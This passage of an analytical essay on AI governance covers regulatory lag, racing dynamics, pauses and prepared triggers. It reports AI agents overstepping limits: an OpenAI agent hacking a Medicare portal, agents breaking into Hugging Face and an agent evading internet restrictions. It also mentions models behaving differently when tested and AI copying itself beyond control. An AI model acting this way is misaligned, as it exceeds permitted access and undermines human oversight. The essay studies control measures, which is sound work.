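| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
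| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach, and the agency didn't know about the breach for 84 of them. Even an instant response to OpenAI's email would have shortened the total by only five days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have found out without the email. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it now thinks it's better to warn people with partial information.

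The agency also lost time. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, so nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before anyone began testing whether the flaw was real. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had opened earlier that year, heard about the breach only after a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told it.

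Officials might have moved faster in a more serious incident, since OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patient records and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But they had also been much slower before. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency had to disclose between 2018 and 2025. In 117 cases, the agency told the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of the breach. AI did not cause that delay, but faster attacks would make it more harmful.

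Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government responded to the breach by setting up a taskforce and ordering an urgent review. The government is also considering whether to make companies report such incidents, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A reporting duty could have shortened the four weeks or more between OpenAI recording the incident and sending its email, but not the weeks before that, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the incident.

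### From proposal to enforcement in Europe

The European Union's AI Act shows how long the later stages can take. The law bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices. It also sets separate requirements for companies that develop general-purpose models.

| Date | Stage | Months since the proposal |
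|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) | 79 |
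| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) | 87 |

BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models to 2 August 2026, about 63 months after the Commission proposed the law. AI time horizons double roughly every seven months by older estimates and every four months by newer ones. Over 63 months, the older rate gives nine doublings, or about 500-fold growth, and the newer rate gives almost 16, or about 55,000-fold growth.

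The second figure is too high for this period, because the four-month pace is recent. If the doubling time was seven months until the end of 2023 and four months after that, there were still about 12 doublings, or roughly a 5,000-fold increase, between the first draft and the first possible fine.

But a count of doublings doesn't measure how outdated a law is. A ban on social scoring is just as useful when AI systems can complete longer programming tasks, and a system that can work for twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice as much harm. The count also leaves out the law's effects before the end of the period. Some bans applied from February 2025, and companies began preparing before anyone could fine them.

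Part of the delay was deliberate. Legislators took 39 months to pass the law and put it into force, then gave companies and regulators another 24 months to prepare before the rules on general-purpose AI were enforced. Faster lawmaking could have shortened only the first period. During the second period, the Commission had to staff a new AI Office with specialists whom AI companies could pay far more.

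The slow passage of the EU's AI Act also had an advantage. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for models with many uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added such rules to the final law. If they had passed the original proposal within a year, they would have had to amend it to cover the models that now cause the most concern.

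The EU postponed the high-risk duties because standards bodies had not finished the technical documents that tell companies how to comply, and because some member states had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026, days before the original deadline. The EU can evidently change a law in about eight months when the change is narrow and many of the affected companies want it. This is some evidence that disagreement and complexity delay legislation more than parliamentary procedure does.

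### Faster laws in American states

American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about a year after its introduction in January 2025. A California senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. Counting from that first attempt, the state took about 23 months to put a law into effect.

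New York legislators introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025 and passed it in June. The governor signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. Illinois has pursued its own bill, SB 315. When states legislate separately, one can act while another is stalled, but companies may face conflicting duties.

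With a doubling time of four months, there are between five and six doublings in 22 months, compared with almost 16 for the European law. The California and New York laws are quicker partly because they require less, mainly that the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

That narrowness leaves out the development that matters most to Vinge's argument, which is AI speeding up research. Chan and colleagues reviewed mandatory reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the EU, and found that the rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which measurements to report. A company could therefore comply fully while its research accelerated, and the government might not find out.

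### The evidence dilemma

A government that notices a possible danger still has to decide how much proof it needs before it acts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer in the meantime.

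More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the report, and its more than 100 expert contributors included Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly. People who disagree about the pace of AI can therefore agree that this dilemma is real. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say which mistake is worse.

Collingridge had described much the same problem, but evidence about AI comes late for additional reasons. Developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and keep much of what they know about it private. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Other problems appear only in ordinary use. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing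 conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

Summarising the evidence also takes time. The report came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. At a doubling time of four months, a legislator who relied on it a year after that cut-off would be using evidence three doublings old.

Whether a government should wait to regulate depends on how soon the harm would arrive compared with proof of the danger. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of AI system will cause $100 billion of damage, and a rule costing $10 billion would prevent it. Adopting the rule now costs $10 billion, while doing nothing costs $20 billion on average. The government could also wait a year, learn whether the danger is real, and adopt the rule only if it is.

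If half the damage happens during that year, waiting costs $12 billion on average, which is 20 per cent of $60 billion (the $50 billion in damage plus $10 billion for the rule), so acting now is slightly better. If only a tenth of the damage happens in the first year, waiting costs $4 billion on average and is clearly better.

The example assumes that the early rule works. If a rule written without good evidence has only a 50 per cent chance of working, acting now costs $20 billion on average, the same as doing nothing. Waiting is then the better choice in both cases, provided the evidence leads to a rule that works. So faster AI progress doesn't automatically favour early regulation. It strengthens the case when damage would come quickly or be impossible to undo, and when people already know which measures would help.

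Governments can sometimes avoid choosing between acting early and waiting by funding better evidence first. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce incident reporting, safety evaluations and whistleblower protections. These measures are useful even if the feared danger turns out to be small, though their effect is uncertain because they are new.

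### Rules that don't name the technology

Some legal scholars answer the pacing problem by pointing out that a government doesn't need a new law for every invention. In the same book, Marchant and Carter's *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (2011) discusses laws that set a goal and leave the method open. For example, a detailed rule might require hospitals to use passwords of at least eight characters, while a principle would require them to keep patients' records secure, which would still make sense if passwords disappeared.

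Italy's response to ChatGPT shows that regulators can act quickly when an existing law covers a new technology. The EU's general data protection law, adopted in 2016, applies to any handling of personal data. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian privacy regulator used it to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made changes and restored the service about four weeks later. The regulator already had legal powers, staff and grounds for a complaint, so it did not need parliament to act.

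Detailed rules can become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But developers can now also improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers questions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make training thresholds less useful. The drafters partly anticipated such problems by allowing the Commission to adjust the threshold without a new law. They also wrote the main duty in general terms, requiring developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce serious risks.

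Even a law written in general terms may not cover a particular case. The Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach violated existing law. Laws against breaking into computers usually require that a person intended the access or knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says its agent took actions the company did not intend. Civil liability is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues explain that several companies may share responsibility for one AI system, and that an injured person may struggle to trace the harm to any particular decision.

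Broad principles also move some of the work from legislators to regulators and courts. A company that must take "reasonable" precautions may not know what that means until a regulator publishes guidance or a judge decides a case, which can take years. A regulator can apply a principle only to something it knows about, so broad principles help with delays in drafting laws but do little about delays in noticing new technology. Italian officials could use ChatGPT themselves, but Australian officials had no way to see an unreleased agent.

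### When governments have acted in weeks

Governments can move quickly in an emergency. On 3 October 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, even though the House of Representatives had rejected the first version. In 2020, Congress passed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion on 27 March, 16 days after the World Health Organization first called Covid-19 a pandemic. Payments began reaching households in mid-April. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public before the end of that year, whereas new vaccines had usually taken about ten years.

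In each case, people could follow the damage day by day, and almost nobody needed a long study to see that banks were failing or that hospitals were full. When the House voted down the bank rescue, American share prices fell so sharply that dozens of members changed their votes within four days.

The necessary organisations also already existed. The American tax agency had bank details for millions of households, and drug regulators had procedures for authorising products in an emergency. Treasury officials had sketched a bank rescue in April 2008, five months before they needed it. Vaccine researchers had worked on related coronaviruses for years. Governments paid for doses before the trials ended so that manufacturers could start production early.

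Finally, most of these measures gave people money instead of forbidding something profitable, so few organised groups fought them. Broad wording also helped. The Treasury had asked Congress for money to buy bad mortgage assets, then decided within two weeks to invest directly in banks, which the law was general enough to allow.

Speed led to expensive mistakes. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Congress accepted the risk of such losses because delay would also have done serious harm. However, a badly written restriction on a technology may be harder to correct than an overpayment.

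New rules for banks took much longer than the rescue. Congress passed its main reform in July 2010, but banks did not have to comply with one of its best-known parts, the limits on trading for their own profit, until July 2015. That was 82 months after Lehman's bankruptcy, longer than the EU took to get from its first proposal to enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. Regulators spent years deciding which trades to forbid, while banks argued over the definitions. The comparison suggests that governments pay for emergency relief quickly but restrict industries slowly, whether or not AI is involved.

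AI could cause the kind of emergency that governments handle quickly. If it suddenly put millions of people out of work, unemployment figures would show the damage within a month or two, and governments could pay benefits through existing systems. A large cyberattack would also be hard to miss, although officials might need longer to find the source and repair the affected computers.

Outsiders might not see rapid self-improvement inside an AI company, experts would probably dispute what the measurements meant, and no regulator has long experience of managing it. Governments might also have to restrain some of the world's richest companies while those companies promised large benefits. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to be too fast for normal policymaking, and note that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

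An emergency law also comes after the damage has begun. That can be enough when money repairs most of the harm, as it did for many depositors and employers in 2008 and 2020. An emergency law helps much less against an engineered virus that is already spreading or an AI system that has copied itself beyond its developer's control.

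## Whether competition makes a slowdown impossible

If governments can't act much faster, people could try to gain time by slowing AI down. Vinge thought competition would defeat any such attempt. He wrote that forbidding advances in automation by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He did not say when rivals would behave this way. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, helps answer that.

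### A game between two rivals

Suppose two rival companies or countries, A and B, each choose whether to race towards superhuman AI or hold back. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and score 2, though each would have scored 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument works best in this situation.

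However, these scores leave out any danger from the AI itself, and Vinge thought that even fear of it would not stop the race. Suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which both sides score −10. The average scores are then:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −0.1, 2.6 |
| **A races** | 2.6, −0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

A now does better by holding back if B does too, but still does better by racing if B races, because the danger exists anyway and A would rather not lose as well. Either a truce or a race can therefore last, depending on what each side expects of the other. With these scores, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 69 per cent likely to do the same.

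If the probability of disaster is *d*, the confidence A needs in B is (1 − *d*)/(13*d*). When *d* is 20 per cent, A needs only 31 per cent confidence. When *d* is below about 7 per cent, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Other scores would give other thresholds, but in general fear can remove the temptation to break a truce without removing the reason to match a rival who is already racing. Vinge's claim therefore requires not only competition but also that the rivals distrust each other or that at least one of them thinks the danger is small.

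Verification can make a truce last even when neither side fears the technology. Suppose the scores in the first table are monthly and the game lasts a year. If A secretly starts racing, and B finds out after two months and races too, A gains one point a month for two months, then loses one a month for ten. If B finds out only after eight months, A comes out ahead. But quick detection doesn't help if a two-month lead is enough to win outright, as it might be in Vinge's hard takeoff.

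An agreement to slow down is easier to keep among a few rivals than among many. If each rival has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, an agreement between two holds about 90 per cent of the time, and one among twenty holds only about 36 per cent of the time. A government can also make racing unprofitable for companies in its country by fining those that race, but countries have no authority above them that could do the same.

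### Past restraint

Scientists and governments have held back from promising technologies before. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The experiments would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or put DNA from animal viruses into them. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to the risk.

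No one is known to have broken the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, even though the technique looked very valuable. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, and by 1978 researchers had bacteria making human insulin. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. The few laboratories able to do the work also relied heavily on public funding, which they could lose by ignoring the moratorium.

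Restraint over human cloning has lasted much longer. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child. Nobody has given credible evidence of a cloned baby, although Chinese researchers reported cloning monkeys in 2018. Countries gave up little by holding back, because few people wanted a clone and the method was unreliable. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts.

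Germline editing, which makes genetic changes that later generations inherit, matches Vinge's prediction more closely. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until it was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. So a custom against the technique did mean that somebody else used it first. But a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, China tightened its laws, and no race followed. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious inherited disease can already avoid it by screening embryos, so a rival had little to gain by copying him. This restraint may not last, since American start-ups were raising money in 2025 to study embryo editing.

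Nuclear testing is the hardest of these cases, because the rivals were enemies and the weapons mattered greatly to them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later, and in October the Soviets set off the largest bomb ever exploded.

The treaty that the three countries signed in 1963 worked better. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests because they were harder to distinguish from earthquakes and the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. All three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, but the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign and continued atmospheric tests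 until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A full ban opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested from then until the end of 2025.

Vinge's claim is therefore wrong as a general rule. But people mostly held back when they had little to lose, when the pause was short, or when they could get what they wanted another way. AI developers would give up far more by slowing down than a few months of experiments, and a slowdown would be harder to verify than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre but would find it much harder to tell whether the software running on them was improving its successor.

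### The companies in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy follows the reasoning in both tables, where a rival that holds back alone gets the worst score. In July employees of leading AI companies appealed for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

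The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and several pauses followed:

- On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- On 31 August Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.
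- In late September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. News reports a few days later said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Competition didn't make these pauses impossible, even though giving up a major release is expensive. But the companies were responding to faults in their own systems, and a model that attacks strangers' computers can also bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence about whether a company would hold back a model that worked as intended. Most were also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between two of them.

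On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to help build its successors, and that a more capable system that behaved like the agents in the Hugging Face attack could do far more damage. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he thought that within six to twelve months such agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

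Amodei proposed three steps, each of which would change the incentives rivals face. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that companies could check on one another. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he said would need government support because some kinds of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he acknowledged how hard it would be to verify that authoritarian states were complying.

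The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators as well. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between those two companies could slow the most advanced work, at least until someone else caught up.

METR's assessment found that Anthropic was still speeding up in the meantime. A company can sincerely prefer a truce and still race while it has none, as the second table predicts, so this isn't necessarily hypocritical. For the same reason, statements of support are weak evidence that a company will slow down.

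Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown. In September he called for the United States to develop AI "as fast as we can", though Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he did not think speed justified releasing unsafe products. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that only weeks earlier he had said companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, and someone who believes that has no reason to slow down for fear of that outcome. Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would slow down.

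### The governments

The American and Chinese governments both rejected Amodei's call. Alberto reports that President Donald Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had also backed tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which gave Beijing grounds for suspicion.

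On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. None of those measures limits how fast a company can develop AI, but outside auditors could make a later limit easier to verify.

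In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described its aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

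When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xi, according to Chinese state media, wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. But at a summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports.

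The dialogue therefore doesn't restrain either country's research. An alert after an accident also doesn't reveal to a rival a secret training run that goes well. It may help a little by giving both governments more evidence about the danger. If that evidence convinced both that racing was likely to end badly, each would have more reason to keep a truce.

Chip sales to China affect how long America's lead lasts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. By late November, leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Tighter controls would let American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead, but they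 might also convince China that the real purpose of a slowdown was to keep it behind.

### Congress and Wang's warning

The Democrats, Trump's opponents, won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections, starting in January 2027. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, which could slow AI a little even without a national law.

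On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of fully unconstrained self-improvement. He called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable, which contradicts Vinge. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted every company to devote most of its computing power to customers instead of self-improvement.

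Wang did not promise that Meta would slow down any further. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang had warned about a path without offering an alternative. Fithian thought the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

Some members of Congress want to start with a national pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang that action could not wait until 2027. Ansari supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations until a new government department had staff and safety rules. It would ban superintelligence outright, with prison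 sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations.

An American law pausing AI development would bind the leading American companies but not their foreign rivals, and Vinge expected laws of this kind to fail. If a Chinese developer were eight months behind and kept going at the same speed, it would reach the Americans' level eight months into the pause. The law would have gained some time, but extending the pause beyond that point would mean giving up the lead.

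Other bills would give the government more power without stopping development. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, which would give outsiders some of the information needed for any limit on speed. By early December none of these bills had become law, and Trump could veto any that passed.

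### Whether a few more years would help

The economist Noah Smith doubts that a slowdown would help much, even if governments could arrange one. In a November post on his blog Noahpinion, he argued that if an intelligence explosion is possible, slower progress will only postpone it. He estimates that halving the pace might delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and that frightened governments might slow progress but would never stop it. He also expects safety research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins, because the machines would improve far faster than people could study them.

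His arithmetic shows that a slowdown gains more time the earlier it starts. Halving the pace of progress doubles the time remaining, so starting five years before an intelligence explosion gains five years, while starting six months before gains six months.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be valuable. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong, and believes studying them for longer could greatly reduce the danger. Institutions could use the time too, since even Smith's shorter delay would be about long enough to pass one more narrow AI law like California's or New York's. But the delay is worth little if researchers and legislators don't use it, or if what they learn from today's models doesn't apply to much more capable ones.

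Smith also treats the explosion as running at full speed once it begins, but a rule could slow the loop itself. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improvement among the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November. Forcing each round of improvement to take longer would greatly slow growth, even if the gain from each round stayed the same. Such a limit would be difficult to maintain because it would have to hold when breaking it was most profitable.

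Smith also thinks ordinary progress is already so rapid that people might struggle to tell it from an explosion, which supports slowing down more than he allows. If he is right, extra years would help schools, employers and courts even if no explosion ever came. He concedes that pacing might work if progress is steady, so his objection applies mainly if an explosion is coming.

People also disagree about how many years would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, but he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. In a reply the next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He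 would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Delay would also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei hopes, some patients will die in every year of delay who could have been saved. Whether two extra years are worth those deaths depends on how likely a disaster is and how much two years of work would reduce the chance, and nobody has measured either. If the chance fell from 10 per cent to 5, most people would probably accept the delay, but if it fell only to 9.9, many would not.

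## What can be prepared before the capabilities arrive

Much of the preparation for advanced AI doesn't require a slowdown. A parliament too slow to respond during a rapid transition can pass a law beforehand that takes effect when the transition begins. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare such responses early and activate them as evidence comes in.

Preparation works only for problems that people can describe in advance. But they can know that an epidemic will require vaccines, or that a regulator will need access to a company's records, without predicting exactly what a machine will do.

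### Which problems can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, makes the broadest case for preparing early. They argue that once AI can do much of the work of human researchers, the world should expect about a century of technological progress in a decade. They think this holds even if AI never speeds up its own improvement, computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly than now. A new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained program onto every suitable chip it owns.

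At ten times the usual pace, the 23 years between the first atomic explosion and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would shrink to about 28 months. Elections would still happen every few years, and diplomats would still need as long to negotiate a treaty.

The estimate of a century of progress in a decade depends on how much AI can speed up research. Chan and colleagues caution that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. But if a century of progress took thirty years instead of ten, institutions would still face more than three times the usual rate of change.

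MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that would force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration.

One response is to leave these problems to the machines. If AI systems will soon be much better than people at solving problems, work done today may be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some challenges but not for all. They give four reasons why a challenge may not be able to wait:

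- It may arrive early. Somebody might use AI to design a dangerous virus before any AI system can help protect people from it.
- The opportunity to deal with it may pass. Rivals might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to sign afterwards.
- Early decisions may set precedents. The first courts to decide whether an AI system can own property will influence later ones.
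- The solution may take a long time to carry out. If a vaccine factory takes three years to build, excellent advice in 2030 can't make it ready that year.

A problem with none of these features can reasonably wait. For example, nobody needs to design the tax system of a vastly richer economy yet. But waiting for AI help only works if people will be able to trust it. A government that postpones everything and then can't tell whether its AI adviser is reliable will have no plan and no safe way to make one.

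### Finding out what the companies are doing

The first of Chan and colleagues' three priorities is for governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their own research, which existing reporting rules don't reliably reveal. The researchers suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors, on three subjects:

- *Whether an explosion is likely.* Companies would report how they divide spending between staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Economists need these figures to estimate *r* and find out whether a shortage of chips would stop a runaway.
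- *Whether one has begun.* These reports would cover the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which software becomes more efficient.
- *Whether people are still in control.* Companies would explain how they decide to use a new system more widely, which important research decisions it influences, who supervises it, and what has gone wrong.

Companies could still report selectively, so Chan and colleagues also suggest letting outsiders test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or stationing auditors inside the company, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The researchers would apply the strictest rules only to companies with the most capable systems, which would spare most smaller firms the expense.

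Reporting on whether research is accelerating is the easiest of the three priorities to justify, because the information is useful either way. If research isn't accelerating, the reports would help a government avoid an expensive mistake. They would also create a risk, since rivals could learn from a leak how to speed up their own research.

### Ways to slow and steer research

The second priority is to develop ways to control an intelligence explosion. A government could make further development conditional on safety measures, such as close monitoring of automated research, or limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. It could also agree with data-centre operators on how to pause a single research job without shutting down the whole site. It could require dangerous tests to be run on computers with no outside network connection, so that a system could not escape or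 send out its own code.

Anthropic has adopted a small limit of this kind. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company said on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. If each round of improvement takes 90 days, a 14-day wait makes it about 16 per cent longer, while a 90-day wait doubles it. But if automation cut a round to ten days, the 14-day wait would more than double it. The rule therefore has little effect now but would slow a runaway much more.

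Governments could also influence the aims of AI research. Chan and colleagues mention tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power, and promises to buy a product, such as a treatment for a neglected disease, if someone develops it. These measures speed up useful work without slowing anything else, so a government can adopt them without an agreement with a rival country.

Finally, the researchers want countries to reduce the risk of war. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead might attack first. To make this less likely, governments could share incident reports, fund research into verifying agreements, and state clearly how they would respond if another country rapidly expanded its automated research.

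### How a prepared trigger works

Many of these measures would be expensive or harmful if a government used them too soon. One solution is to agree on a measure now but put it into effect only when a chosen indicator crosses a set threshold. Someone also needs to have a duty to carry it out when that happens.

American stock exchanges have a good rule, set in advance, for when to stop trading. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020 without anyone having to meet to decide on it. The index is public and exact, so nobody could dispute that it had crossed the threshold, and the rules then required the exchanges to stop trading.

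The speed of AI research is much harder to observe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evidence also arrives late, since test scores describe finished models.

A good threshold allows for these delays. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research every year, and society could not cope with eight times the normal pace. If collecting the evidence takes six months and carrying out the response takes eighteen, the pace will double twice before the response takes effect, so the threshold can be no higher than twice the normal pace. If officials have prepared the response so that it takes effect immediately, only the six-month delay remains, and they can set the threshold at about 5.7 times the normal pace. Preparation therefore lets a government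 wait for stronger evidence, which reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm.

### The test at Anthropic

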